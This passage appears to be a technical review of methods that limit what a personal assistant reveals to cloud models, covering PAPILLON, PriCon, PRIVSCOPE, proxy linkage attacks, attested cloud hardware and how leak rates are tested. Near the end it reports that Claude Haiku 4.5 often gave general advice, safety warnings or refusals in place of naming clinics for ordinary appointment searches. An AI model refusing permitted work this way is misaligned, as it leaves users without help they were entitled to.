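Next, they collected 166 real queries in which users disclosed something about themselves, often without any name or number that a redactor would catch. They used an automatic optimiser to revise PAPILLON's prompts on these queries for good answers, well-formed prompts and a high $k$ score, but not for fewer leaks of listed private items. They then tested the revised prompts on held-out PUPA queries, with GPT-4o-mini as the cloud model. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

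| Local model | Answer quality | Private items leaked | $k$ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.3 → 48.1 | 44.5 → 33.3 | 72.5 → 74.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.2 → 67.4 | 29.1 → 11.0 | 94.7 → 95.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7 → 82.8 | 24.9 → 35.8 | 96.0 → 94.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 26.9 → 45.6 | 55.0 → 62.1 | 93.9 → 94.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47.5 → 64.8 | 54.4 → 63.0 | 95.5 → 94.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.4 → 79.7 | 35.1 → 66.5 | 93.7 → 89.4 |

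Llama-3.2-3B improved on all three measures, but four of the six models leaked more private items than before. Li and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to improve quality and privacy together. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the two largest models also leaked more.

The $k$ score hardly moved, and it fell for three models even though the optimiser was set up to raise it. A score of 95 corresponds to about 150 million people, so the estimator detected almost nothing identifying in most of the rewritten queries. Li and colleagues suggest that many of them contained no personal details, or only details without public statistics, and that the program defaulted to the full 400 million. They did not measure how often that happened.

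This fallback could make a dangerous payload look safe, because an unusual trait is both highly identifying and less likely to appear in official statistics. The estimates come from what GPT-5-mini learned about populations in training, and Li and colleagues did not check them against real figures. They found that $k$ tended to be lower for queries with more private items (a correlation of −0.40), but they point out that the method makes this almost inevitable.

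A controller also can't query GPT-5-mini about a live payload without sending that payload to another cloud provider. It could instead use a stored table of rough population shares and treat any trait missing from the table as rare. The estimate would be too crude to give the user as a probability of identification, but it could distinguish a payload that matches thousands of people from one that matches a handful.

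### Disguising the subtask

The subtask itself reveals information that changing the items cannot hide, and Seeam and colleagues exempt this information from their rule. Wang and colleagues try to hide it with PriCon, a system that sends the cloud model a different problem with the same mathematical structure.

In PriCon's main example, a regional health authority has to divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals. If placeholders replaced the hospitals' names and the quantities, the request would still reveal that the region is short of supplies, and perhaps that an emergency has begun. PriCon can hide the setting, or both the setting and the type of calculation.

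To hide only the setting, the local model rewrites the task as a general allocation problem and then puts it in a different setting. Hospitals become AI training jobs, and medical supplies become computer chips. The cloud model explains how to divide the chips, and the device applies the same procedure to the supplies.

Hiding the calculation as well requires a different mathematical form. For one type of supply, let $d_h$ be what hospital $h$ needs, $x_h$ what it receives, $w_h$ its priority and $B$ the stock. The original problem is

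$$\min_{x} \sum_h w_h\, \ell(d_h - x_h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_h x_h \le B, \quad 0 \le x_h \le d_h$$

where $\ell$ measures the harm of a shortage. PriCon turns this into a search for the cheapest route. Each point on the route records how many units the authority has handed out so far, and each step gives some units to the next hospital. The cost of a step is the weighted harm of that hospital's remaining shortage. The local model then presents the problem as routing messages through a communication network.

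For example, suppose three hospitals need 8, 5 and 7 units, have priorities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and share a stock of 10. Each hospital's harm is its priority times the square of its shortage. The route with the least total harm runs from 0 to 6, then to 8, then to 10, with a total of $0.5 \times 2^2 + 0.3 \times 3^2 + 0.2 \times 5^2 = 9.7$. The differences between these points give the hospitals 6, 2 and 2 units. The cloud model never receives these numbers. It returns a general procedure or a piece of code, which Wang and colleagues call a solution blueprint, and the device runs it on the real values.

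Before anything leaves the device, a local reviewer checks whether the disguised request exposes private values or the real purpose, and whether the device can translate the answer back to the original problem. If the device needs more help later, it sends a request written in terms of the disguised problem.

Wang and colleagues tested PriCon on 100 tasks in areas such as logic puzzles, budgeting and coding. All three local models had failed these tasks alone. After each consultation, the cloud model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, read the whole exchange and tried to identify the setting and the calculation.

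| Protection | Setting guessed | Calculation guessed | Rounds with the cloud model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private values removed | 93–96% | 95–99% | 1 |
| Real request among 20 decoys | 3–8% | 18–30% | 36–40 |
| PriCon, hiding only the setting | 0% | 31–59% | 6–7 |
| PriCon, hiding both | 0% | 0% | 7 |

The figures are for the cloud model's first guess. Even with five guesses, it almost never identified anything when PriCon hid both. The device completed every task under every kind of protection, but it also did so with direct consultation, so the tasks may have been too easy to show a small loss of quality. PriCon used about four times as many tokens as direct consultation.

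One of the models in the local role was GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI runs on its own servers, so the results don't show that a phone could do this rewriting. They also don't guarantee privacy against a provider that knows the method and looks for disguised problems.

The disguise works only when the answer depends on the structure of the problem and not on its subject. Wang and colleagues say it doesn't work for questions about a medication, for example, and suggest answering those from a store of knowledge on the device. It doesn't work for finding real places either, because if the controller disguised the search for dentists as a search for bakeries, the cloud model would return bakeries.

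For a sensitive search of this kind, the controller can widen the request instead. Someone who needs a sexual health clinic could ask for a list of every clinic in the city and its services, then let the device pick. The device could also add decoy searches, but they lose their value with repetition. If the decoys are different each time, only the real subject recurs.

### Many delegations from one user

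The provider can combine separate payloads as easily as separate items. Suppose the resident in the skin-clinic example never makes that search, but makes four others from the same account over several weeks:

| Search | Trait revealed, besides the city | Residents who match |
|---|---|---|
| An optician who takes the insurance | The insurer | 20,000 |
| A gym suitable for someone on night shifts | Night work | 10,000 |
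| A cream for eczema | Eczema | 10,000 |
| A dentist with latex-free gloves | Latex allergy | 4,000 |
| All four together | All of these | 1 |

Every payload would pass a rule that required at least 1,000 matches, but the provider ends up with the same combination as before. A rule applied to one message at a time can't detect this.

The controller could keep a ledger of what it has sent to each provider and calculate the count over the whole ledger. The ledger would still miss anything the user typed into the provider's website or sent from another device. The count would also keep falling as the provider accumulated the user's lasting traits. Eventually, the controller would have to either block useful searches or let the provider learn enough to identify the user.

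A user could try to break the link by sending payloads through an anonymising proxy, a service that forwards prompts without the sender's account or network address. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested this protection in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* They assumed the provider already had a named history for some users, who then switched to a proxy. They used about 172,500 conversations from 25,357 WildChat users and about 4,000 from 146 developers using coding agents.

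The attack uses an embedding model to turn each conversation into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then matches each anonymous conversation to the closest named one, provided the two are close enough. The threshold was set so that the attack wrongly identified no more than 10% of the users without a named history. At that setting, it correctly linked at least one conversation for 50–75% of the coding users and up to about 10% of the WildChat users, compared with at most 5% and 1%, respectively, for random guessing.

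The coding result comes from only about 30 users with a named history, and developers often return to the same project, which makes their conversations easy to match. Requests to a personal assistant are probably more varied, but the assistant sends many of them, and one correct match counts as success. If each conversation had an independent 1% chance of being correctly matched to its user, the chance of at least one match would be 7% after seven conversations and 63% after a hundred.

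Rewriting the text barely reduced these matches. Pham and colleagues tried a program that changes writing style, a scrubber that replaces identifiers and removes habits such as emoji, and text designed to mislead the embedding model. None of these methods chooses which facts to remove based on what the task needs, so the effect of task-scoped disclosure on linkage remains untested. It should help by removing carryover, which tends to repeat the same details in unrelated tasks, but it can't hide a recurring need, such as a monthly search for the same treatment.

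Even without a named history, the attacker could sort conversations by author much better than chance. An outside source could then supply a name. The AOL search logs and the Netflix Prize data are the classic cases in which people could be identified by matching traces of their behaviour with other data. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) explains that such attacks used to take expertise and a lot of manual work, which language models can now reduce. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) adds that k-anonymity was designed for structured databases, not for attackers who can reason about free text. A high count therefore doesn't guarantee anonymity.

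### Hardware that proves what it runs

An alternative is to let the model work on the full payload but prevent the provider's staff from seeing it. In attested cloud processing, a chip in the server measures the running software and signs the result. The user's device checks the signed measurement before it sends anything, and encrypts the request so that only the approved software can read it.

Apple introduced a service of this kind in 2024. *Private Cloud Compute* requires the servers to use personal data only to answer the request, to keep nothing afterwards, and never to make the data available to anyone else, including Apple's staff. The design also aims to prevent an attacker from singling out a particular user's requests.

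In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, which use NVIDIA and Intel chips. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that all the Google hardware is listed in a public-style ledger that nobody can rewrite. For components that could leak user data, the proof must rely on chips from at least two independent suppliers. Apple promised to publish all the software for inspection and said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

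Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for its Gemini models. To make requests harder to link to a user, relays run by other companies hide the user's network address, and a separate server exchanges the device's credentials for an anonymous token, so the request doesn't carry the user's identity. At launch, the system discarded user data at the end of each session. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory that works across devices. Because a user's history can now stay on the servers, protecting it there matters more.

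These services replace trust in a provider's promises with trust in its hardware, software and procedures:

- **The software may have flaws.** Proof that a server runs a certain program is not proof that the program is secure. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a vulnerability in Apple's service that earned its discoverer $150,000.
- **Outsiders can't check everything.** When Google launched its service, its servers checked each other against internal reference values. An outside auditor had reviewed the design, and Google published digital fingerprints of its application software, but it had only planned to let outside experts inspect the proofs.
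- **Company procedures still matter.** Apple (2026) issued a report, through the accounting firm Ernst & Young, on its own controls over the system that provisions the servers. Such a report is useful evidence, but it isn't something a phone can verify before each request.

Attested processing is also available only for certain models, and it protects data only while the data stays inside the protected hardware. Pham and colleagues note that functions such as web search are harder to support in this hardware than with a proxy. In the dental search, any ordinary search engine that the cloud model uses still receives the query.

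Minimal disclosure and attested hardware work well together because their weaknesses differ. Minimal disclosure can't hide the subtask or stop a provider from combining payloads, but attested hardware keeps the provider from reading the payloads. If the hardware or software fails, minimal disclosure limits what an attacker can take.

The controller can also be less strict about which items are necessary when the service is attested. In the earlier calculation, it had to be more than 80% sure that the search needed an item before sending that item. If attestation cut the expected harm of a needless exposure to a tenth, that threshold would fall to about 29%. The controller could then mention a wheelchair that the user forgot to bring up, and get a better list of dentists. But the model's own web searches would still need the stricter threshold, since the search company is outside the protected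 system.

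## Testing whether the rule works

The final dental message gives the exact name of the user's insurer because the search requires it. Most published tests would count that as a leak, and many would give a perfect privacy score to an empty message, which would find no dentists. A buyer or developer has to find out what each system's leak rate measures before comparing them.

### What each measure counts

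Seeam and colleagues tested their program, PRIVSCOPE, with most of the common measures. For each task, they listed the sensitive facts and recorded whether each one came from the current request, the profile or the task history. They counted a fact as leaked if the payload contained it word for word or in an equally specific paraphrase. A less specific form, such as a city in place of an address, didn't count.

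| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any leak | Share of tasks whose payload reveals at least one listed fact | How many facts leaked, and whether the subtask needed them |
| Facts leaked | Average share of a task's listed facts that the payload reveals | Which facts leaked, since each counts equally |
| Working-state leaks | The same two shares, for profile and history facts only | Whether the user also mentioned the fact today |
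| Injected facts | Share of working-state facts that the controller added and the request did not contain | Whether the addition was necessary |
| Attacker recovery | How well a model guesses private values from the payload | Anything else the provider knows about the user |
| Task success | Share of answers that judges call usable | Whether the device then finishes the job correctly |
| Candidates preserved | Share of the unprotected list that reappears | New candidates that are just as good |
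| Delay | Time taken to edit the payload | Time lost to a failed search and a second call |
| Cost | The cloud provider's charge | Work on the device, and the cost of useless answers |

The first two measures can give very different impressions of the same system. If a task has $m$ sensitive facts and each leaks independently with probability $q$, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - (1 - q)^m$$

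With four facts and $q = 0.56$, the share of tasks with any leak is 96%. Halving $q$ to 0.28 lowers it only to 73%. This measure suits facts that must never get out, such as passwords, but it understates large improvements for other facts.

Scoring the dental message shows a more basic problem, because the message follows the rule on every item and still counts as a leak. Suppose a tester lists all ten items in the draft as sensitive. The final message reveals one of them exactly, the insurer, so 10% of the task's facts count as leaked. Seven of the ten, including the insurer, came from the working state, so 14% of those count as leaked. The insurer also counts as an injected fact, because the user wrote "my insurance" and the controller supplied the name.

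Yuan and colleagues tested their masking on 1,000 texts that contained labelled personal data but no task. Deleting everything gave 0% leakage, so they also measured the share of private values missing from the masking program's table, which was 100% when everything was deleted. Neither measure penalises unnecessary masking. One set of search patterns written by GPT-5 hid about 95% of the names by masking runs of capitalised words, but 80% of the items it masked as names were not names.

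### The test of PRIVSCOPE

Seeam and colleagues built 100 requests for medical appointments from 50 random combinations of a visit type, two firm constraints such as "weekday only", and three or four sensitive facts. GPT-4o-mini wrote two requests for each combination and had to include every sensitive fact word for word. One combination was a diagnostic visit for somebody who had eczema, was worried about a sexually transmitted infection, worked a night shift and had a bus journey after six.

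The local controller added context from an invented profile and task history. The researchers sent each draft payload to the cloud model unchanged, then repeated the task with three protections: PRIVSCOPE, Presidio, and prompting the local model to rewrite the payload. The local model was Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters. The researchers used each of GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the cloud model, and three judge models voted on whether each answer was usable.

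| | No protection | PRIVSCOPE | Presidio | Rewriting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any leak | 96% | 88% | 94% | 97% |
| Facts leaked | 81.2% | 56.0% | 58.2% | 63.2% |
| Tasks with a working-state leak | 100% | 92% | 100% | 99% |
| Working-state facts leaked | 9.5% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Injected facts | 5.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Attacker recovery | 64.3% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 39.6% |
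| Task success, GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 82% | 73% | 86% |
| Task success, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 17% | 1% | 6% |
| Task success, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 84% | 63% | 85% |
| Candidates preserved, GPT-4o-mini | n/a | 54.1% | 25.5% | 49.9% |
| Candidates preserved, Claude Haiku 4.5 | n/a | 24.7% | 21.3% | 16.9% |
| Candidates preserved, Gemini 2.5 Flash | n/a | 69.6% | 7.5% | 58.8% |
| Reduction in payload length | n/a | 17.8% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
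| Delay | n/a | 3.13 s | 0.04 s | 2.03 s |

In a separate breakdown by origin, the share of profile facts that leaked fell from 17.7% without protection to 0.0% with PRIVSCOPE. A score that gave more weight to direct identifiers fell from 9.9% to 3.1%.

PRIVSCOPE leaked the least on every measure, although its share of facts leaked was only about two points below Presidio's. Its clearest advantage over Presidio was that it kept answers more useful. With Gemini, Presidio cut task success from 89% to 63% and preserved almost none of the original candidates. The rewriting prompt kept the answers useful but protected much less.

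### Reconciling the leak figures

Two of the leak measures don't fit their definitions. A working-state fact is one of the listed facts, so any task with a working-state leak has a leak. The first row of the table should therefore never be lower than the third, but it is lower for all four methods. The most likely explanation is that the first two rows count only facts from the user's request, although Seeam and colleagues write that the second row covers every source.

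The sizes of the figures support this explanation. With PRIVSCOPE, 92% of tasks leaked at least one working-state fact, yet the average share leaked was only 3.3%. If the tasks had similar numbers of these facts, each must have had at least $0.92 / 0.033 \approx 28$. A request had at most four sensitive facts of its own. Without protection, then, the share leaked from all sources together could have been at most

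$$\frac{4 + 0.095 \times 28}{4 + 28} \approx 21\%$$

and not the 81.2% in the table.

The same arithmetic helps to explain how 92% of tasks could leak something from the working state when no profile fact leaked. The working state also includes the task history, so all of those leaks must have come from that history. With 28 facts per task, 3.3% is about one fact. The injected-facts measure, which covers only facts that the request did not contain, was 0.3%, so the other 3.0 points were facts that the user had also mentioned in the request. A typical leak was therefore probably a complaint that the user named both today and in an earlier task, which is much less worrying than an unrelated appointment from last month.

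The failure rate for profile facts may be above zero even though the count was zero. If a system has no failures in $n$ independent tests, the highest plausible failure rate at the 95% level is about $3/n$, so 100 clean tasks are compatible with a failure rate of 3%. A zero can also result from removing too much. Some of the requests were for a clinic "in network", and a search for one needs the insurer's exact name, which comes from the profile. Either the count left insurers out, the controller never put them in the draft, or PRIVSCOPE withheld them from searches that needed them.

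The 88% is harder to judge, because Seeam and colleagues labelled each fact by its origin and not by whether it was needed for the search. They also told GPT-4o-mini to present the medical facts as reasons for the visit and the other facts as constraints on it, so many of the facts serve a purpose in the search. Somebody with eczema may need a clinic that treats skin conditions, and the payload has to mention that in some form. But the controller could ask for suitable appointment times without mentioning the night shift. The 88% would be a good result if it consisted of facts like the eczema, but a poor one if it consisted of facts like the night shift. The evaluation doesn't separate the two kinds, so it doesn't directly measure over-disclosure as the paper defines it.

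Attacker recovery is more informative, because it also covers facts that PRIVSCOPE blurred. A model received only the edited payload and tried to fill in the private values. A second model gave one point for an exact or nearly exact answer and half a point for a partial one. Claude Haiku attacked while GPT-4o-mini judged, then they swapped roles, and the researchers averaged the two rounds. Recovery fell from 64.3% to 23.1%, a large enough drop to make the comparison between payloads convincing.

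A provider might recover more than 23.1% of a user's secrets, because the attackers tested were small models with no account history, earlier payloads or outside records. Seeam and colleagues call the result re-identification risk, but their attackers never had to identify a person. They also report no score for an attacker given only the bare subtask, so it is unclear how much of the 23.1% came from the payload and how much from guessing.

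### What the usefulness figures can support

With GPT-4o-mini, PRIVSCOPE succeeded on 82 of 100 tasks, compared with 87 without protection. If the two sets of tasks were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{100} + \frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{100}} \approx 0.051$$

The 95% range extends about twice that on either side of the 5-point loss, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 5.

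A paired test would be more precise because both methods were tested on the same tasks, but it couldn't establish a loss either. The evidence of a loss would be strongest if exactly five tasks changed, all from success to failure. If protection made no difference, five changes would all go in the same direction with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The tasks also came in pairs from 50 combinations, so they contain less information than 100 unrelated ones.

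The result is therefore within sampling error, but PRIVSCOPE may still lower the success rate. Success with Gemini also fell by five points, which makes a small real loss more plausible. A buyer who would reject a ten-point loss can't rule one out from this test.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is little help in measuring how much protection reduces task success, because it succeeded on only 9% of tasks even when it received everything. Seeam and colleagues inspected its 400 answers and found that it often gave general advice, safety warnings or instructions instead of naming clinics. They suggest that it scored higher with PRIVSCOPE, at 17%, because the edited payloads contained fewer details that prompt a refusal. A tester should first check that a cloud model can do the task without protection.

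The figures for preserved candidates lack a similar check. GPT-4o-mini returned 54.1% of the original clinics after PRIVSCOPE edited the payload, but a cloud model can give different lists for the same payload. That result would be excellent if two unprotected runs shared only 60% of their clinics, but if they shared 95%, it would suggest that the payload had lost something important. Seeam and colleagues report no repeated run. They also don't describe checking whether the clinics existed or had a free appointment, so a judge could have accepted a plausible list of invented ones.

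Models also did nearly all the grading. Seeam and colleagues acknowledge that model judges can be biased and don't replace human evaluation where safety is at stake. They describe the model that wrote the requests as separate from the cloud models under test, but in their appendix they name GPT-4o-mini as the writer. GPT-4o-mini therefore wrote the requests, served as one of the cloud models, and was one of the two models used for attacking and judging.

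The comparison with a rewriting prompt is weaker than it looks. The local model's instructions were to keep details that might help, to be specific, and to "Be mindful of sensitive information when not required". The prompt didn't include which part of the job the cloud model would do or which facts the device could apply later. A fairer comparison would give the local model the written subtask and an instruction to justify each item. Seeam and colleagues also didn't test PAPILLON or PUFT, or remove PRIVSCOPE's stages one at a time. They attribute the zero for profile facts to the binding table and the fall in injected facts to the necessity checks. Both explanations are plausible, but the test doesn't isolate either cause.

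All 100 tasks were searches for medical appointments. The results are good evidence that PRIVSCOPE reduces exposure in that kind of search, but they don't show how it would handle a travel plan, a letter or a question about symptoms.

### Changing the local model

Seeam and colleagues repeated the privacy test with five local models: Llama 3.2, Phi-3, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Each model built and edited the draft payload. Attacker recovery ranged from 19.4% to 23.8% with PRIVSCOPE and from 43.4% to 65.2% with the rewriting prompt. This supports their claim that PRIVSCOPE depends less on the local model. The rewriting prompt made the payload longer than the original with two of the five models, by 33% in the worst case.

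PRIVSCOPE's share of tasks with any leak still varied from 50% to 97%, and its share of facts leaked from 18% to 63%. The researchers attribute this to how much detail each model put in the draft. The models with low leak rates may instead have removed facts that the search needed. The researchers made no cloud calls in this part of the test, so there are no success rates to help show which explanation is right.

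Comparing these results with the main test also gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. Llama 3.2 was one of the five models, so its attacker recovery with the rewriting prompt must have been at least 43.4%, compared with 39.6% in the main test. Injected facts with PRIVSCOPE fell from 0.3% in the main test to 0.0% with all five models. A difference of nearly four points between two runs of the same method makes PRIVSCOPE's six-point lead over Presidio in the main test seem less certain, but its lead over no protection is far too large to be explained by such variation.

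The delay depended more on how wordy the draft was than on the size of the model. On a MacBook Pro with 16 GB of memory, editing took 3.1 seconds with Llama 3.2 and 3.8 seconds with the larger Qwen 2.5, but 9.7 seconds with Phi-3, which wrote long drafts with more items to judge. A few seconds hardly matter in a search for a dentist, but they would add up over a job with twenty delegations.

Cost is a minor consideration here. With PRIVSCOPE, 1,000 tasks cost $0.12 with GPT-4o-mini, $0.53 with Gemini and $1.42 with Claude. That was 13–23% less than with the rewriting prompt, whose longer payloads led to longer answers. Presidio was even cheaper, partly because the answers were short and unhelpful, so a tester should compare the cost per successful task.

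### One system, many leak rates

Tests of PAPILLON, a rewriting system from 2024, show that a leak rate means little outside the test that produced it.

| Test | Local model | What counts as leakage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, real queries | Llama-3.1-8B | Share of listed private items in the rewritten prompt | 7.5% |
| Li and colleagues, real queries | Five other models | The same | 11.9–39.3% |
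| Ryu and colleagues, real queries | Llama3.2:3B | Share of listed private items sent word for word | 26.3% |
| Ryu and colleagues, real queries | Qwen3.5:2B | The same | 59.1% |
| Ryu and colleagues, real queries | Gemma4:e2B | The same | 78.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, general queries | Three models | Share of queries in which any unneeded sensitive detail survives | 3.0–38.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, medical questions | Three models | The same | 46.7–62.7% |
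| Yuan and colleagues, agent tasks | Qwen3-4B | Share of values named in a privacy policy that remain word for word | 85.4–95.5% |

The 7.5% that Li and colleagues reported was the best of six results and came from one local model. Ryu and colleagues later ran the official code on 600 queries from the same collection. They measured 26.3% with the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, close to the 24.9% that Li and colleagues had found with that model. The original measurement therefore holds up well when the collection and the local model are the same.

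Changing the local model had a much larger effect. With Gemma4:e2B, PAPILLON leaked three times as much as with Llama 3.2, although its answers were far better. A tester can't assume that a more capable local model will leak less. The leak-detection method mattered less in this case. When Ryu and colleagues replaced exact matching with PAPILLON's own judge, the three figures changed to 28.8%, 61.0% and 71.3%.

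Huang and colleagues used a different measure. They ignored details that the task needed, which lowers the leak rate, but counted a whole query as leaking if one unneeded detail remained, which raises it. Yuan and colleagues counted every value that the user's policy named, whether or not the task needed it. Their tasks included returns and cancellations, which require an order number. They also had to extend PAPILLON to use tools, which Li and colleagues had not designed it to do.

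The ranking of methods changes from test to test. With all three local models, PAPILLON leaked far less often than Presidio on Huang and colleagues' general queries, but it leaked far more often than Presidio on the medical questions. In Yuan and colleagues' shop tasks, PAPILLON leaked nearly twice as much as a pattern-based filter.

Usefulness scores are no more comparable across studies. With the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, PAPILLON's answers met the standard on 60.9% of queries in Li and colleagues' test and 24.2% in Ryu and colleagues'. Li and colleagues compared them with the answers users had originally received from ChatGPT or GPT-4, while Ryu and colleagues used new answers from GPT-4o.

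### An acceptance procedure

A buyer therefore needs to test the rule on the tasks and models that the system will use. The first step, before anyone sees a payload, is to label each fact with its origin (the request, the profile, the task history or the controller's own guess) and the least specific form that the subtask needs, which may be nothing. A detector of names and numbers can't assign these labels, so two people should label the facts separately and set aside any on which they disagree.

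The tasks should come in pairs that use the same fact, where one request needs it and the other doesn't:

| Fact | Request that needs it | Request that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance carrier | "Find a dentist who takes my insurance." | "Find a dentist. I'll pay for this visit myself." |
| Former dentist's name | "When is the dentist I saw last year open?" | "Find a dentist near home." |
| Weekly physiotherapy | "Find someone to take over my weekly physiotherapy." | "Find a dentist I can see after work." |
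| Tooth pain | "My tooth hurts. Who can see me today?" | "My tooth hurts, so I'm staying in. Suggest a comedy." |

The system passes a pair only if it sends the fact in the first case and withholds it in the second. A system that always sends the fact, or always withholds it, gets half of the individual decisions right but passes no pairs. One that decides at random passes about a quarter of pairs. In their benchmark, Huang and colleagues varied which details were essential to each task, but they don't report a score for matched pairs.

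Next, the tester counts both kinds of error. Let $n(f)$ be the level of detail that the subtask needs for fact $f$, and $s(f)$ the level that the payload contains, with 0 for nothing and $x$ for the exact value. Then

$$\text{over-disclosure} = \frac{\#\{f : s(f) > n(f)\}}{\#\{f : n(f) < x\}}, \qquad \text{over-removal} = \frac{\#\{f : s(f) < n(f)\}}{\#\{f : n(f) > 0\}}$$

Each denominator includes only the facts on which that error is possible. In the dental search, nine of the ten items should be vaguer than the exact value or absent, and four should be present in some form. The two rates separate messages that an ordinary leak rate confuses:

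| Dental message | Facts leaked | Over-disclosure | Over-removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Final message | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Empty message | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The tester should report both rates by origin, and list any leaked passwords or account numbers individually so that an average can't hide them.

The labels could be wrong about what the subtask needs, so the test also has to run each job to the end, including the device's choice from the cloud model's list. Three comparisons make the success rate meaningful: the full payload, a second run of the full payload, and the local model alone. The second run shows how much the answers vary by chance, and the local model's result shows whether delegation was worthwhile.

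The test tasks must also be new to the system. Ryu and colleagues report that 100 of their 600 test queries repeated the text of queries they had used to develop or select their prompts.

After counting individual facts, the tester should attack the payload as a whole, since items that are harmless alone can reveal something together. The attacker should be at least as capable as the cloud model and should receive every payload from the job, as in Wang and colleagues' test, along with any account history the provider would have. A second attacker should receive the same history but only the bare subtask. If the first recovers 23% of the private values and the second 15%, the added context accounts for eight percentage points.

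People should check a sample of the judges' verdicts. When Li and colleagues asked five people to review 50 of their leak judge's scores, the majority agreed with 86% of them. Most of the disagreements were false alarms, which are safer than missed leaks because a missed leak would let a bad system pass the test. The sample should therefore include plenty of payloads that the judge passed as clean.

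The buyer should set the limits before seeing any results, and apply them to the whole range of plausible values instead of the average. At success rates like PRIVSCOPE's, the margin of error is 10 percentage points either way with 100 tasks and about 3.5 with 800. For a fact that must never leave the device, 300 independent tests without a leak would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%.

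A pass applies only to the two models tested together. A new local model may write longer drafts, judge necessity differently or break the output format, so the tester has to repeat the whole procedure. Changing the cloud model doesn't alter the first payload if the settings stay the same, but the new model may need more detail to give a usable answer, or be able to infer more from what it receives. The tester then has to recalibrate the level of detail, revise the labels, and repeat the success test and the attack. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the tester should also run a small set of the paired tasks, with invented users, on a regular schedule.
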